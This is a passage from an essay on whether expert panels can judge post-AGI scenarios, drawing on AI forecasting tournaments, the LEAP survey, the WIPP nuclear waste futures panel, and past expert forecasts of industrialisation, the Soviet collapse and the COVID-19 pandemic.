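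The climate questions give another reason for caution. Specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also less accurate on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields the specialists expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Four results are too few to tell whether the AI experts understood their field better or were simply optimistic about it, as specialists in general may be, and AI happened to progress quickly.

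Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own subject were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but as individuals they didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. A post-AGI scenario usually assumes that some important trends have broken, so a reviewer can't rely on either rule to judge it.

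The institute had also hoped to use early scores to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe, but the correlations between accuracy so far and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. An organiser who chose only the most accurate participants would get people who disagree about extinction roughly as much as the rest. In 2024, Karger already expected this, because people who disagreed sharply about 2100 had made similar forecasts for the next few years.

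More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that only five AI experts answered.

### The institute's current panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a survey due to run for three years. It launched with 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, as well as computer scientists and people from the AI industry. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The tournament had asked each person for about 50 hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey in the first three rounds.

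The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasting round held in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that most of the panel agrees by 2100 that AGI has arrived. Both groups' median probability for that assumption was 80%, so someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. AGI here means a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical work, and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

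The panelists were predicting their own panel's opinion, and there may be nobody to count the votes in 2050. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. An earlier round asked what share of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of AI in 2030, and the institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes. These differ because a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

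The superforecasters now expect AGI about as soon as the experts do. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, against 46% from the five AI experts. The 2026 question is different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but that large gap has disappeared. The obvious explanation is news about AI, which would mean that a few years of events closed a gap that months of discussion had not. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the tournament's forecasts came before ChatGPT, which appeared a month after the tournament closed.

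Both groups may still underestimate how fast AI will progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take humans. When the survey opened on April 20, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was close to both medians with more than seven months of the year left.

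If the panel is underestimating progress in general, 2050 is probably too late, though nobody can say by how many years. But a system can improve quickly at software and still do badly in some other occupation, and LEAP's definition requires success in all of them.

### From the machines to the society

LEAP also covers AI's effect on society. In the 2026 round, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. The superforecasters' answers were nearly identical. But forecasters who agree on the size of a change may know little about its character. A panel could accept that AI will matter as much as agriculture and still have no idea who will own the machines or whether elections will continue.

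Expertise seemed to make less difference when the institute asked about something closer to daily life. About 68% of the experts and 67% of the public thought that over 20 years AI would make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters' habits of thought may have protected them from a popular worry, or they may have missed something obvious. It is hard to tell which, because they have no track record on questions about friendship.

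These results justify a limited division of labour. A panel should give AI researchers the most say on what machines will be able to do in the next few years, and ask several of them, because the median forecast is more accurate than most individual forecasts. Superforecasters are useful for questioning probabilities and dated claims, including the researchers' own. Neither group has earned special authority over the rest of the scenario, and Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between their forecasts, since both could be too high or both too low.

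In one scenario, hardly anyone works for a living in 2045 and politics is calm. An AI researcher can say whether machines could plausibly do the work by then. A forecaster would ask how often countries with mass unemployment have stayed calm, and might well find the scenario unlikely. But the unemployed in those countries were mostly poor, and in this scenario they may be rich. The forecaster has to decide whether the old cases are still relevant, and her score on questions about elections and gold prices doesn't show that she can judge this.

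## The case that no one is qualified, and the panels that tried anyway

Sceptics extend the doubts about forecasters to every other candidate for the panel. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Science cannot settle whether a post-AGI society could work as a scenario describes it.
2. A specialist in a related field who answers the question anyway is outside her competence.
3. An organiser has no means of finding out who would answer it well.
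4. Stating the answer as a probability doesn't make it more reliable.

If all four premises are true, a panel's verdict on a scenario deserves no more weight than a stranger's. Scholars have defended each premise separately, mostly when writing about other subjects. All four were already a problem in 1990, when Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico had to find people who could describe society around a nuclear waste site over the next 10,000 years.

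### Questions beyond the reach of experiment

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the name "trans-science" to questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very small doses of radiation. Experiments with large doses suggested that 150 millirem might raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%. Confirming this directly with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice, more than anyone could ever use in an experiment.

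A verdict on a whole post-AGI society fits Weinberg's definition at least as well, because nobody can create even one such society for a test. Weinberg still wanted scientists to say where science stops, and most scenarios raise some questions that science can answer and others that it can't. If the data centres in a scenario use more electricity than its power stations generate, an engineer can reject that part of it, but she can't say whether people would be content to live there. Telling the two kinds of question apart requires knowledge of the engineering, so the first premise is a reason to limit what specialists rule on rather than to leave them out.

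A question that science can't settle may still have better and worse answers. Regulators had to set radiation limits without the 8 billion mice that a direct test would have needed, so they reasoned from the effects of larger doses. They may have been wrong, but they had more to go on than someone who picked a limit at random. Reviewers of a post-AGI scenario can reason from present societies in the same way, although they have less reason to expect present patterns to hold.

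### Experts outside their own field

An economist who reviews a whole scenario will have to judge something outside economics. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), uses the title phrase for experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Medical researchers who tested his claim about cancer didn't find the benefit.

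Experts who trespass on another field often can't see what they are missing. A chemist who hasn't read the medical literature doesn't know which results count against her view, and a career of being right about chemistry may make her too confident about medicine.

This objection is strongest when other people know more about the subject than the forecaster does. An economist who predicts how soon AI will be able to repair a lift is ignoring the people who build robots. But no one specializes in whether rich people without jobs will stay calm in 2045, so if she predicts that, she isn't overstepping in quite the same way, though no one is in a position to correct her.

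Ballantyne points out that many questions need evidence from several fields, and he recommends modesty and collaboration. Collaboration works when the other field exists, as development economics did when Jones reviewed Davidson's report, but there are no specialists in post-AGI politics for an organiser to recruit.

### Finding experts without a test

Even if someone does have good judgment about post-AGI societies, a panel's organiser still has to identify that person. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two people who both claim to be experts. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each one gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people say about each one's competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

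Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. A novice in the year 2000 can't tell whether an astronomer is right to predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can see whether it happens. After enough such predictions, people who know no astronomy can tell who is good at it. A scenario for 2100 will be just as easy to check in 2100, but an organiser who needs a panel this year can't use that result.

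Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman observed that if a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Ten reviewers who learned about AI risk from the same few books may have a milder version of this problem.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if only an expert in it can recognise another. This happens when outsiders have no test for expertise in the subject and it isn't linked to another subject that has such a test. An organiser with poor judgment in the subject may then choose reviewers with the same flaws, become more confident when they agree with her, and choose the next panel by the same standard. Thorstad's complaint about Open Philanthropy's panel and the foundation's own worry about groupthink were about similar problems.

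Nguyen doesn't think the search is hopeless, and his second condition shows where an organiser might start. Much of a post-AGI scenario is linked to subjects with good tests. Engineers who say how long a power station takes to build have built some, and outsiders can see whether those stations produce electricity. So the third premise fails for those parts. The premise is much harder to answer for a claim about what people would want once nobody needed their work. For such a claim, the organiser can still compare arguments and look for conflicts of interest, but no test would show her that she had chosen badly.

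### Numbers without a basis

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the most direct attack on expert judgment about AI's long-run effects. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on extinction forecasts, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise.

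In their account, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to point to similar past cases, as a car insurer does. Insurers might disagree by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is close enough for their business. People have compared human extinction from AI to the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. No one can tell from these cases whether AI developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

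A forecaster can use theory to estimate the risk of an event no one has seen. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often a large one should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

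That leaves forecasters' own judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative models behind it.

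Past scores are a poor guide to how well a forecaster judges very unlikely events. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million risk a probability 10,000 times too high. To be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster ahead would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with the Brier score, so someone could exaggerate every remote danger throughout her career and keep an excellent record.

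The numbers may not even reflect what experts feel. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist if their estimate were about a thousandth of that.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They had written that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle about who has to justify themselves, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the danger.

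They also think that if anyone's estimates deserve some credit, it should be the forecasters' rather than the AI experts'. Since then, the superforecasters' predictions about AI progress have proved less accurate than the experts', which makes that preference harder to defend but doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

The lack of similar cases is just as much a problem for a panel that only has to say whether a scenario is plausible. The problem with tiny probabilities is less visible but remains, because a reviewer who calls a scenario plausible must think it is likelier than some minimum, and her record can't show whether she sets that minimum sensibly. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of clearly defined milestones, such as results on a capability test or effects on the economy, and a post-AGI scenario usually contains several of these on the way to 2045.

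Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He accepts that expert opinion may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe but says policymakers don't have to ask for it as a probability. But leaving out the numbers has a drawback, as Jones's "very unlikely" showed.

### Sixteen experts for 10,000 years

An organiser with a deadline can't wait for philosophers to settle these questions. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a set of rooms cut into a bed of salt, about 2,150 feet underground and 26 miles east of Carlsbad, New Mexico. The US government planned to bury waste from its nuclear weapons programme there. Federal rules limited how much radioactive material could escape in 10,000 years. Earlier calculations had shown that nothing would leave an undisturbed repository for 50,000 years, so the main danger was that somebody would dig or drill into it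 without knowing what it was. Assessing that danger meant judging what future societies might do.

*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how Sandia chose its Futures Panel. In the spring of 1990, the staff looked for people who could suggest experts by contacting government agencies, public interest groups, journal editors, prominent writers on the future, and professional bodies such as the American Anthropological Association. They sent letters asking for nominations to seventy-one people, who could also nominate themselves, and received 126 names. Seventy of the nominees said by the deadline that they were interested, and a committee of three university professors picked sixteen.

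The committee had nine criteria. Six applied to individuals: tangible evidence of expertise, professional reputation, willingness and time to take part, an understanding of the general problem, impartiality, and no economic or personal stake in the findings. Each team also needed a balance of disciplines and members who lived near enough to work together. The whole panel had to represent the various groups concerned.

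None of the nine criteria was a record of correct predictions about society, and nobody could have had such a record over 10,000 years. The committee had to rely on credentials, reputation and the absence of obvious bias, which are the weaker items on Goldman's list. The three professors came from outside Sandia, but one of them, the decision analyst Stephen Hora, later questioned the experts and was lead author of the report on them.

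The panel was much broader than those of the AI contests. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) lists backgrounds in history, demography, economics, law, political science, sociology, geography, physics, engineering, climatology, agriculture, risk analysis and futures studies. The Boston team had a futures researcher, a lawyer, a sociologist and a physicist. The Southwest team had an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a geographer, and a physical scientist who had become a social scientist. They had never met before, and by their own account their views of humanity ranged from optimistic to cynically pessimistic.

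Sandia first brought all sixteen together for three days of briefings, training in probability and a tour of the site. It then gave them about two months to study the problem and asked each for roughly two weeks' work. At a second meeting they discussed the futures they had imagined, and decision analysts helped them turn their beliefs into probabilities.

### Four ways to imagine the future

The four teams had the same assignment but approached it differently. The Boston team mostly worked backwards. It asked what could physically damage the repository, what activity might cause that damage, and what kind of society would do it. It also wrote some very detailed futures, including one in which most people no longer believe in science as we practise it. The team knew that so much detail made each future unlikely, and intended these futures to widen the reader's imagination.

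The Southwest team worked forwards from assumptions about the site and the region to five broad futures. In four of them, technological knowledge grows, declines, stays where it is, or collapses and recovers. In the fifth, the area passes out of American control. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, describes this future as a "Free State of Chihuahua". The team ruled out a few events as too fantastic, including visits from extraterrestrials and the ability to revoke gravity.

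Both Washington teams focused on natural resources. Washington A described four ways the world might use them, from a massive increase in consumption to a steady state with extensive recycling, and allowed society to move from one to another. Washington B chose a few factors, such as resource prices, climate and government control, and combined every level of each with every level of the others. This method can in principle cover every possibility, but only in terms of the factors the team thought of.

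### What the numbers showed

In the summary by Hora and colleagues, two teams estimated the probability of a first intrusion within the 10,000 years, and their figures ranged from 0.0095 to 0.07. The other two estimated that people searching for resources would drill 0.86 and 0.93 boreholes per square mile in the first 300 to 500 years, and none after that.

A later table in the report converts the estimates into approximate chances of at least one intrusion. These rows come closest to describing the same thing.

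| Team | Type of intrusion | Near future | Far future | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 1.0% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Resource exploration and extraction | 8.9% | 12.4% | 20.2% |
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The highest figure for the whole period is about twenty times the lowest. Washington A's 20.2% is also well above the summary's maximum of 7%.

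The 0.93 seems to come from an arithmetic slip, so the close agreement between the two borehole figures may not be real. For the first 200 years, Washington B gave a 70% chance that resource prices would rise. It put the chance of drilling at 40% if they did and 20% if they didn't, which makes 34% overall. People would drill above the repository only if the government had lost effective control of it, which the team thought 20% likely, so the chance of drilling there was 0.34 × 0.2, or 6.8%. The report gives this figure but then also uses 27.2%, which is 0.34 multiplied by the 80% chance that the government keeps control.

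The team expected an average of two boreholes per square mile if drilling took place. Using the 80% for both the first 200 years and the next 300 gives the published 0.93. Using the 20% gives about 0.23, which fits the 1.0% in the table. Boston therefore expected nearly four times as much drilling as Washington B, but a reader of the summary would think they had independently reached almost the same answer. Finding this kind of mistake requires no knowledge of the year 5000.

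Disagreement within a team could be far larger. The Boston team hadn't finished its estimates for wells that inject waste into the ground, so the organisers wrote to its members asking for figures. Three replied, without giving reasons, and their answers implied chances of intrusion of 1.1%, 29% and 82.3%. Hora and colleagues said they had less than full confidence in these figures.

### Why the authors didn't average them

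Hora and colleagues refused to average the four teams' figures because the teams had defined intrusion differently, some in broad categories and some in narrow ones. Their time periods also differed. The Boston team's near future ended about 400 years after the site closed, while the Southwest team's ended after 500.

Adding up the probabilities of different kinds of intrusion made no more sense. Boston's estimates implied a 99% chance that somebody would build a dam in the area, but a dam wouldn't release any waste. They also implied a 49% chance that people would reopen the site to store more waste there, which wouldn't be an accident. A total that included these would be very high but a poor measure of the danger.

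The authors thought the qualitative findings were perhaps the panel's most valuable contribution. The regulations treated exploratory drilling as the worst intrusion anyone needed to consider, but the teams also considered archaeological digs, tunnels, injection wells and mining machines that might not recognise radiation as a hazard. They also doubted that the United States would still control the site after 10,000 years, since governments rarely last that long.

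A warning meant to protect future people could endanger them, because people who remember that something is buried at the site but have forgotten what it is may dig for it. The Boston team judged an archaeological intrusion fifty times more likely if the site survived as a myth than if everyone had forgotten it. Two of the four teams recommended that the government consider leaving the site unmarked.

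The Southwest team had seen how quickly a warning can lose its meaning. The government had set off an underground nuclear explosion about six miles from the WIPP less than thirty years earlier. Benford and colleagues found a single weathered marker at the test site. It had moved from its original position, and its text was more about the test than the hazard below.

Sandia then recruited a second panel of thirteen people to design markers, and a member of each futures team discussed the findings with them. Trauth and colleagues explain that the designers had to consider whom they were addressing before they could write a message. The designers could use the idea that a half-remembered site attracts diggers even if they didn't know whether the chance of a dig was 1% or 20%.

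### Whether to ask for a number at all

Hora and colleagues defended their method by arguing that "the choice is not whether expert judgment will be used." An analyst who avoids asking experts about the future still has to assume something about it. They thought it better to collect these judgments openly, where others could inspect them.

In 1992 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on safety standards for a second proposed repository, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. One question was whether anyone could make scientifically supportable predictions of the probability that people would breach the repository within 10,000 years. The National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) concluded that no one could.

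The council, which carries out studies for the Academy, proposed that instead of relying on the probability, regulators should assume that somebody drills through the repository and calculate how well it would still protect the public. The law required the new standards to be consistent with the council's advice, and EPA (2001), the environmental agency's rule for Yucca Mountain, confirms that the agency considered it.

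Sandia was right that judgment enters the analysis anyway. The federal guidance for the WIPP let analysts cap their assumptions at 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. That is about 78 per square mile, or 90 times what the Boston team expected. Although the cap was not a forecast, someone at the agency had to judge that it was high enough.

The council couldn't avoid assumptions about future people either. Radiation harms only people who are exposed to it, so a safety standard needs some assumption about where they live. *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* puts the behaviour of human society over very long periods beyond the limits of scientific analysis, and tries to say openly where it relies on informed judgment instead. According to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain* (1995), a newsletter article that quotes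 the committee member Thomas Pigford, the committee acknowledged that there was no scientific basis for predicting where future people would live or how they would act. It still adopted a probabilistic approach to the question.

The council was right that collecting a judgment carefully doesn't give it a basis. Sandia recruited widely, trained its experts and recorded the sessions. These precautions let readers trace the 3.7% to the people who supplied it, but they can't show that the figure is close to the truth. Readers may also forget how different the figure is from the measurements of salt and plutonium used in the same safety calculation.

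The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Hora and colleagues themselves called it folly to predict what the future will be, and recommended asking what futures are possible. The council's plan to assume a borehole still requires someone to suggest that people might drill. Their main disagreement was over whether to attach a probability. For a period of 10,000 years, the council had the better argument, because assuming a borehole tests the repository without relying on anyone's guess about society. Sandia had the better answer for officials whose regulations require a probability, because they must supply one whether or not anyone is qualified to estimate it.

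Sandia's experts also had an easier question than most post-AGI panels. They only had to say who might disturb one piece of ground, and how. Benford and colleagues thought they were probably no better at predicting the next 10,000 years than the first farmers of Mesopotamia were at predicting the modern world, but they considered their task feasible because only a few features of the future affected it. A reviewer who has to judge work, politics and daily life in 2045 can't narrow the question this way.

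She does have a much shorter period to think about. The Southwest team thought extrapolation might work for roughly the first 225 years, because some countries have lasted that long and life in the European world of the 1760s bore some resemblance to life today. They could point to little besides the Catholic Church and a few buildings that had lasted a thousand years. A scenario set in 2045 falls well within the first 225 years, but if AGI brings centuries of ordinary change in twenty years, the number of years is a poor measure of how far she can extrapolate.

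## Whether expertise survives when society changes

Experts published their expectations when Britain industrialised, when communism fell and when COVID-19 disrupted everyday life. Comparing those expectations with what happened is the best available test of whether expert judgment stays reliable when a society changes quickly.

### Economists who watched industrialisation begin

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo pioneered growth theory in the country where modern growth was beginning, and they didn't expect that growth to last. The historian E. A. Wrigley explains their reasoning in an article for the economics website VoxEU. Production needed land, labour and capital. A country could add workers and capital but not land, which supplied the raw materials for almost everything, including the charcoal for smelting metal. To produce more, people had to farm worse soil or work the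 good soil harder, so the returns to labour and capital would eventually fall. Smith expected low wages and profits in any country that had become as rich as its soil and situation allowed. Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make that condition permanent.

Wrigley considers this an excellent argument about every economy up to then, and he restates it in terms of energy. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight, and they supplied nearly all the energy people used. Food and fodder fuelled the muscles that did most of the work, and firewood provided heat. By the mid-nineteenth century, British ironworks would have needed a forest the size of Britain to make the iron they normally produced if they had still used charcoal.

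Coal removed this limit. At first it supplied only heat, but the steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could drive machines and vehicles too. By the 1850s England and Wales produced over 240 times as much coal as in the 1560s.

Ricardo published his main book in 1817. By Wrigley's figures, coal had already supplied 79% of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of that century. Ricardo didn't have these figures, which scholars have only recently compiled, but he had spent most of his life in London, where people had long heated their homes with coal. He knew about coal, but it had no special role in his theory.

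Wrigley may be too hard on these economists. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, they acknowledged that trade and technical progress might postpone the end of growth, and some historians think they regarded that end as very remote. If so, they were wrong only about timing, but this was still a large mistake. Anyone who had used their theory in 1817 to judge an accurate description of Britain in 1900 would probably have rejected the description.

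Much of pre-industrial economic theory survived the Industrial Revolution. A farmer who keeps adding workers to one field still gets less from each new worker, and Italy in the 1860s still used energy much as Tudor England had. The theory went wrong in assuming that people could get more energy only by growing more plants. An economist in 1750 who read a scenario with Victorian quantities of iron would have been right to ask what the furnaces would burn, but mistaken to conclude that the scenario was impossible.

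### Specialists and outsiders on the Soviet Union

The Soviet collapse is harder for experts to explain away, because many of them had spent whole careers studying the country. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) reviewed what those experts had expected. In 1987 nearly all of them thought that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would stay within the communist system. William Odom, for example, a senior Soviet analyst in the US Army, thought Gorbachev would almost certainly lose control of any fundamental change, and inferred that Gorbachev must want something smaller. Odom was right that fundamental change would escape Gorbachev's control, but wrong to assume that Gorbachev would see the danger and avoid it.

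Some outsiders did better. The newspaper columnist Bernard Levin wrote in 1977 that new leaders would rise through the party, hide their doubts and end the Soviet system without gunfire or general strikes. He suggested 14 July 1989 as the date, "for neatness' sake". The American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in 1979 that the system could blow up in the 1980s, and pointed to rising death rates and tension between nationalities. In a 1969 collection on the Soviet future, four of the six non-academic contributors treated collapse as a serious possibility, but only two of the eight scholars did. The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1980 that Moscow would lose the Baltic states, Ukraine and Central Asia, but he had trouble getting an academic journal to publish him.

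Lipset and Bence give two main reasons why scholars failed to foresee the Soviet collapse. Political sympathies affected what people were ready to believe. Scholars also wanted to know how the Soviet system worked, so they looked for what kept it stable, while critics looked for weaknesses that might break it. Warning signs were available in Soviet sources, which the demographer Murray Feshbach used to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger. Meanwhile, the CIA and many scholars accepted an estimate, later found untenable, that Soviet output was about 60% of American output.

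These examples probably make the outsiders look better than they were. Fourteen writers are a small sample, and people remember the predictions that came true. In the 1960s the Yale professor Frederick Barghoorn dismissed one prediction of the regime's collapse as the latest in a long line, and the earlier ones had failed. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik was close on the date, expecting a breakdown in the 1980s, but he wrongly thought a war with China would cause it.

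Living under communism didn't help people much in foreseeing its fall either. Four months after the East German regime fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. The New York Review of Books reports that 5% said yes, 18% had expected it but not so soon, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Specialists still disagree about what went wrong in the study of the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* blames the "totalitarian" model, which explained Soviet politics mainly by the actions of a few leaders. Lipset and Bence, however, consider that model the most fruitful. *The CIA Vindicated*, in the same magazine, denies that the intelligence agencies failed. *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* concludes that few analysts could have predicted what happened.

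A panel that judges whether scenarios are plausible has an easier job than predicting the year of a revolution, and Lipset and Bence hold Soviet specialists to a similarly modest standard. They don't expect scholars to have foreseen what Gorbachev would do, because sociologists are better at following slow trends than at predicting leaders' decisions. But they blame most of the specialists for describing the 1980s in a way that ruled out what happened next. A scenario panel has to judge what could happen, and by this standard most Soviet specialists failed at that task.

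### Economists on the move to markets

After communism fell, economists had to advise governments on how to build a market economy. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, writes that no theory of how to do this existed when the Berlin Wall came down. Economists did have theories of markets and some experience of stopping inflation elsewhere, and Poland's government relied on both in the shock programme it began in January 1990. Kolodko and Rutkowski (1991), in *The Problem of Transition from a Socialist to a Free Market Economy*, compared the programme's assumptions with the results.

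| Poland in 1990 | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −5% | −25% |
| Gross national product | −3% | −18% |
| Unemployment rate | 2% | 6.3% |
| Consumer prices | +60% | +580% |
| Real earnings | −20% | −30% |
| Trade balance | −$0.8 billion | +$2.2 billion |

The planners got the direction of every figure right except the trade balance, but inflation was nearly ten times what they had assumed, and industrial production fell five times as much. Kolodko and Rutkowski were critics of the programme and had only early figures. A government asking voters to accept painful reforms also has a reason to publish hopeful forecasts. The economist Andrei Shleifer, writing for VoxEU 20 years later, thought the real declines across the region were considerably milder than the official ones, but he agreed that they had been a surprise.

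The planners had expected firms to produce more once prices were free. According to Kolodko and Rutkowski, state-owned firms instead responded to the sudden drop in demand by raising prices as far as they could and cutting output. Price theory's simpler prediction, that shortages disappear when a government stops holding prices down, held up better. *Stabilization and Transition*, a study of the Polish programme, reports that rationing ended almost at once.

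Roland argues that economists from rich countries expected markets to emerge because they took for granted the institutions that make markets work, such as courts that enforce contracts. Mafias often appeared instead. These economists were also surprised by Russia's long decline and by the success of China, which followed its own path to reform.

Shleifer lists politics among his surprises. Many economists had feared that falling output would bring populist revolts, but in many countries the newly rich "oligarchs" came to dominate. During Russia's financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, some extremely knowledgeable observers said it would set the country back 20 years, yet growth resumed in 1999. The broad economic prediction held up better, as nearly all the countries recovered and ended up with some form of capitalism. Their politics ranged from full democracy to primitive dictatorship. Shleifer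 concluded that economic change is much easier to forecast than political change.

Economists disagreed about how best to reform even after they knew the results. Fischer and Sahay (2000), in *The Transition Economies After Ten Years*, found that faster reform brought quicker recovery and higher growth. A year later Roland favoured gradual reform, which gives governments time to build institutions and keep voters' support.

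### Specialists against informed outsiders

After a single upheaval, it is easy to pick out the wise experts. Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his 2005 study of political experts by collecting forecasts in advance. According to WNYC Studios, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, and by 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions. Jason Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

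Tetlock asked the experts for predictions both inside and outside their own fields. On average, specialists did little better than well-informed people from other fields, and simple rules that extended past trends were more accurate than both groups. Knowledge did help, since undergraduates who had read only a one-page summary did much worse.

These averages hide differences between two kinds of expert, which Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes, borrowing the terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ones. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that foxes predicted better inside their own fields than outside them, while the reverse was true of hedgehogs. The best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%.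 CXO Advisory, which reviews research for investors, adds that hedgehog specialists were especially poor at long-range forecasts, and that even the most foxlike experts were much less accurate than statistical models.

An economist who explains everything by the cost of computing may be a worse judge of a scenario for 2045 than a historian who considers several explanations.

### Social scientists in the pandemic

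Tetlock's forecasts covered all sorts of years, whereas *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested researchers during a sudden shock. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 86 teams of mostly social scientists predicted how American society would change each month for a year, choosing from 12 measures that included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. Every team received 39 months of past data. The organisers gave the same data to 802 members of the public and also tried three simple methods: using the past average, extending a straight line, and assuming random changes from the latest value.

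The social scientists beat all three simple methods on only one of the 12 measures. They did better than the public on four, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. In a second round in November 2020, with 120 teams and a six-month forecast, they beat the simple methods on five measures. On political polarisation, though, their errors were about twice those of a straight-line forecast.

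In the first round, many teams kept their forecasts close to the last few months of data. Several measures then changed sharply at the start of the pandemic and later began to return to their old levels, so the teams made smaller errors in the second six months than in the first. After AGI, such measures might never return to their old levels.

Some experience of the changed society helped. Among teams that took part in both rounds, forecasts for November to April were about 22% more accurate when made in October than in May. The Forecasting Collaborative credits the new data rather than the shorter time between forecast and outcome, because the nearer months had been harder to predict in the first round. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the nearer months were also the most unusual. But if the explanation is right, six months of experience with the pandemic improved expert forecasts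 only moderately.

Teams forecast more accurately if they had published research on the topic, had taken part in forecasting tournaments, relied on past data or used simpler models. How confident they were was unrelated to their accuracy. Around two in five forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first round these were not significantly more accurate than the public's. Team characteristics and methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, so an organiser who selected teams on all of them would gain little accuracy.

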